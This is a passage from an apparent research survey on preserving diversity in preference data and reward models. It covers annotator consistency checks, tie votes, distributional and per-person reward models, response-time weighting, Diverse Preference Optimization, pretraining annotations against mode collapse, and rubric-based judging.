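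One proposed check is to give annotators some of the same pairs twice. If careful annotators repeat their own verdict 95% of the time, an annotator who guesses on a fifth of the questions will do so only 86% of the time. This check also protects variety, because it does not penalise people whose tastes differ from an expert's. But it will not catch an annotator who always picks the longer answer, because that annotator's verdicts will be perfectly consistent.

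Ghafouri and colleagues suggest rewording some of the repeated questions. In the PluriHarms data, one person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The team would drop answers that reflect no real preference and keep real disagreements, but it has not tested whether this improves reward models. Consistency checks also cannot reveal that one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, since both may apply their own meaning consistently.

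### Letting people say they have no preference

People do mark answers as tied when they have the option. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 18% of the judgements that passed quality checks were ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. Ties were most common between models that were about equally popular, with a median rate of 21% among the closest pairs. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that such ties are information rather than noise, because they record that a person values two answers equally.

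Letting people declare a tie can backfire if developers discard the ties, as they often do. Suppose 20% of people prefer coffee to tea and the other 80% don't care. If everyone must choose, and those who don't care split evenly, coffee gets 60% of the votes. If people can declare a tie and the developer discards the ties, coffee gets 100%. Counting each tie as half a vote for each drink restores the 60%. With the ties discarded, nothing in the data would train a model to suggest tea, though always offering coffee might be fine for someone who wants a single suggestion, since nobody in this example objects to it.

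*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Ali and colleagues in which who the annotators were, what rating scale they used and how their disagreements were handled could all change the trained model's behaviour.

Much less evidence supports longer time limits, rest breaks, higher pay and psychological support as ways to make preference data more varied. No one seems to have measured their effect on preference labels, and in Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions figures, a small bonus for accuracy made no difference.

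Liu and colleagues compare bonuses meant to encourage careful annotation. They prove that as a company checks more of an annotator's work, a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality approaches the ideal result faster than a fixed bonus for passing a threshold. They did not test this by paying annotators. If quality is measured by consistency, the bonus would also reward an annotator who always picks the longer answer.

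### Reward models that keep disagreement

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, however divided people are about it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often.

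Suppose that information about grants is worth 10 points to each of 20% of users and nothing to the other 80%, who are well off. Other content is worth 1 point to everyone. The grant information is worth 2 points on average, twice as much as the other content, but it loses 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks answers by how often they win on average against all the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule doesn't account for how much each person gains or loses.

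One remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. Researchers trained such a model on the HH data, which mix comparisons judged for helpfulness with comparisons judged for harmlessness, and it detected the conflict between the two standards. When they marked down answers whose predicted scores varied widely, the reward model was much less likely to prefer answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

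Marking down answers that divide opinion could reduce variety if a developer did it for everything. A religious reply to someone in mourning may get widely varying scores, because some people find it comforting and others find it intrusive. The rule would favour replies that nobody minds much over replies like this one.

Comparisons also reveal less about the spread than one might hope. If the model represents each answer's scores by a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the predicted chance that A wins is

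P(A beats B) = Φ( (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predictions unchanged, so votes alone cannot fix the size of the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds separate quality labels to pin it down.

A bell curve is also the wrong shape for scores from two opposing camps of annotators. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that annotators' scores often form clusters instead of scattering around an average. Its reward model can predict a distribution with several peaks, and did so more often for examples on which people disagreed more.

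Another way to keep disagreement is to train several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains eight so that the share of them preferring an answer matches the share of annotators who did. For example, if five of eight equally weighted models prefer an answer, they represent a 62.5% vote for it. The method doesn't require records of who cast which vote. On real preference data, the eight together matched the vote shares better than any single model that always picks a side, though this is a low bar because such a model can only predict a vote of 100 to 0. The eight models also ranked answers differently from one another, which is more useful because a developer could train a chat model on each and keep several points of view.

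Selecting with several rewards can also help preserve diversity when a model is trained on its own output. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) retrained a small Qwen model for 30 rounds on answers selected for helpfulness, for safety or for a balance of the two. The balanced version stayed competitive on both. In the paper's image experiments, a mixture of three rewards gave the best overall quality and diversity, and a single reward gave the worst. Variation in a reward survived mainly when that reward was used for selection, so the method mainly protects the preferences its designers include.

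### A reward model for each person

The most direct approach is to model each annotator separately, but most annotators make too few choices for this to work. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a method that estimates each person's taste from a handful of choices by treating it as a mix of a few components that all users share.

Predicting an individual's judgements is still hard. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives a language model a few examples of one person's judgements and asks it to predict that person's other judgements. With eight examples, the model predicted helpfulness judgements correctly 52.5% of the time, compared with 48.3% when the examples came from other people. For harmlessness, the figures were 50.1% and 46.0%. On a subset of the data, always guessing the person's most common harmlessness verdict worked about as well as the method.

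The majority verdict of three annotators matched an individual's own verdict much more often, 80% of the time for harmlessness and 77% for helpfulness. The individual was one of the three, which inflates these figures, but the results still suggest that a few examples capture only a small part of what makes a person's judgement different.

Users don't always prefer answers adapted to them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions. One answer in each pair was written with access to facts about them, and the other without. With ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the other one 42% of the time. When the model was told to use personal facts whenever possible, they preferred the personalised answer 35% of the time and the other one 49% of the time.

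### Measuring how strongly people feel

Recording how long people take to choose could stop a mild majority from outvoting a minority with strong feelings. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, rely on a standard psychological model in which a person gathers evidence for each option until the balance reaches a threshold, b. The stronger the preference, v, the sooner this tends to happen. The chance of choosing A is

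1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward gap of 2bv.

Suppose that b is 2, that 60% of people mildly prefer coffee (v = 0.5) and that 40% strongly prefer tea (v = −1.5). Coffee wins 53% of the choices, even though the average preference, 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.5 = −0.3, favours tea. The tea drinkers' stronger preference shows in how quickly they choose. If the model's unit of time is a second, they take 1.3 seconds on average, compared with 3.0 for the coffee drinkers.

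Echenique and colleagues weight each choice according to the time it took. They prove that, with enough data, this recovers the average preference even if every annotator is anonymous and chooses only once. The method worked on simulated data and on a dataset of people choosing between smaller payments soon and larger ones later.

The proof assumes that everyone has the same evidence threshold. A hurried annotator may settle for less evidence and answer quickly without feeling strongly, and the method could then overestimate the strength of their preference. The method also produces a single average, so it changes which preference wins without ensuring that a model expresses more than one.

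In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested the use of response times on real chatbot answers from MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements of each pair. They ranked each annotator's choices by speed, so that slow readers were compared only with themselves, and trained the reward model to give larger score gaps to faster choices. This did not help, probably because annotators also had to rate separate qualities and explain their choices, which weakened the link between time and strength of preference.

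Agreement among the four annotators was a better signal. Using it raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points, and the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary training. People's own statements that a preference was clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. In principle, this method should leave smaller reward gaps where people disagree, and so lead to less sharpening in later training. But Kaufmann and colleagues measured accuracy and did not train a chat model to see whether its answers became more varied.

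### Choosing which pairs to learn from

Negatively correlated sampling and verbalized sampling produce more varied candidate answers, while preference matching and soft preference learning change the training objective. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead changes which candidates the model learns from. It builds on a common version of DPO, in which a reward model scores a pool of answers and training teaches the model to prefer the best answer to the worst.

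Suppose the pool for "Please suggest a drink" contains these six answers.

| Answer | Reward | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 10 | 60% |
| Tea | 9 | 25% |
| Kvass | 8 | 1% |
| Cola | 5 | 5% |
| "Something wet" | 2 | 8% |
| Vinegar | 0 | 1% |

Ordinary DPO would train the model to prefer coffee to vinegar, which makes coffee, already the most common answer, even more common. The new method first sets a margin, such as 30% of the range of rewards, which is 3 points here. Answers within 3 points of the highest reward count as good (coffee, tea and kvass), and answers within 3 points of the lowest count as bad ("something wet" and vinegar). The method then pairs the rarest good answer with the most common bad one, so the model learns to prefer kvass to "something wet". It uses the same loss as DPO, and with a margin of zero it also uses the same pairs.

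In one test, a small Llama model invented people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Among its valid answers, 24% of these details were unique before training, 9% after DPO on freshly generated answers, and 54% after the new method. The paper's abstract calls this "45.6% more diverse", but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points. The share was more than six times as high with the new method as with DPO. A separate reward model scored the answers about equally.

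In another test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With the margin at 30%, the new method's lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than the DPO model's, but their reward was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared in 11 of them. The new method's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average reward.

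The gain was much smaller in complete stories. When the original Llama model wrote a paragraph from each list, the new method's stories contained only 15% more distinct words than DPO's, and their reward was about 2% lower. Raising the margin to 50% increased the gain to 30% and the loss of reward to 7%. The method also needs a large pool of answers, and here it used 100 per title. Because it relies on the reward model's scores to identify good answers, it will never choose an answer that reflects a minority taste if the reward model scores that answer badly, however rare it is.

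### Labels that steer the story

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, try to stop fine-tuning from narrowing what a model writes about. Their "annotations" are labels that a language model writes for each text, such as its topic, location and characters, not human ratings.

The researchers, most of them at Apple, insert these labels before each passage of the pretraining text, so the model learns to predict a wide range of labels as well as the text that follows them. Each fine-tuning example contains a request, labels and an answer, but training adjusts only how the model writes the answer, so the way it chooses labels stays roughly the same. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes its own labels, such as "LOCATION:Baghdad", and then a story that fits them.

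To measure variety, an AI judge recorded eight attributes of each story, including genre, location and the main character's name. The table gives the average entropy of these attributes, which is higher when they vary more.

| Model size (parameters) | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary SFT | After training with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 |
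| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 |

The paper's headline figure, a loss of diversity six times smaller than with SFT, comes from the largest model, which lost 0.26, compared with 1.68 with SFT. For the other two models, the loss was 3.7 and 2.3 times smaller. Scores on reasoning and knowledge tests were about the same as with SFT. The largest model solved 36.4% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 35.4% with SFT.

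The method also made the model less dependent on varied fine-tuning data. When the researchers limited the fine-tuning stories to a few topics, an ordinary model's stories became similarly narrow, while the labelled model's narrowed much less.

The main drawback is that developers have to label the original training text, so they cannot add the method to a finished model. When the researchers used labels only in fine-tuning, most of the gain disappeared. The gain also shrank when the model answered without writing labels first. All the models were small, and the comparison was with SFT alone. Preference training might still teach a model to favour certain labels.

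### Written principles instead of many annotators

Developers can also write down what makes an answer good instead of asking many people to compare answers. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI model judges answers by a list of principles. Rubrics work the same way but list more specific criteria, often for a single request.

Written rules can add variety that annotators' votes would remove. A developer could require replies about grief to mention both religious and secular sources of comfort, even if most annotators would prefer a purely secular reply. People can also read a rule and object to it, which is harder to do with a reward model.

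Having an AI judge apply written rules removes the differences between the people who would have applied them. If annotators are told to reward "supportive" answers, one might choose reassurance and another a practical plan, so the dataset would contain both. A single AI judge would probably apply one interpretation to every answer. The reward also omits qualities that nobody wrote down, such as the timing of a joke. The rules themselves come from people, so Ghafouri and colleagues' doubts about unstable human judgements apply to the rules too.

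A compromise is to derive the criteria from people's choices, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. A language model read ten comparisons at a time, with the preferred answers marked, and proposed ten criteria to explain them. After five passes it merged the duplicates, leaving 12 criteria in one run. A simple statistical model then learned how much weight to give each one. The weighted criteria predicted people's choices 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge without the criteria.

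That figure comes from only 291 comparisons, all strong preferences. The rubric also used the same weights for everyone, so it describes what the participants typically liked. With more data, a developer could fit different weights for people with different tastes, which would restore some of the variety that a single rubric removes.

### Different words, same story

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, examined how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall. Both became less varied even when the researchers used training methods designed to preserve diversity. Their preliminary explanation is that the model learns to exploit implicit signals in the preference data, and training then amplifies those signals.

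Diverse Preference Optimization may vary the wording of stories more than their plots, and Lanchantin and colleagues tested it mainly by counting words and names. If a reward model slightly favours hopeful endings, the rare answers that pass its threshold will tend to have hopeful endings too. Sixteen stories could then use 58 different keywords and all be about someone who loses hope and regains it.

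Springer and colleagues' measure is less superficial because it includes narrative structure as one of its eight attributes. But the average over all eight can rise because names and places vary more, even if the plots stay the same. Measures of content can also disagree. Karouzos and colleagues found that stories by the final Olmo models had become more alike in meaning, yet the stories still counted as logically distinct on a test of whether texts contradict or imply one another. A developer who wants varied plots therefore has to compare the plots themselves.
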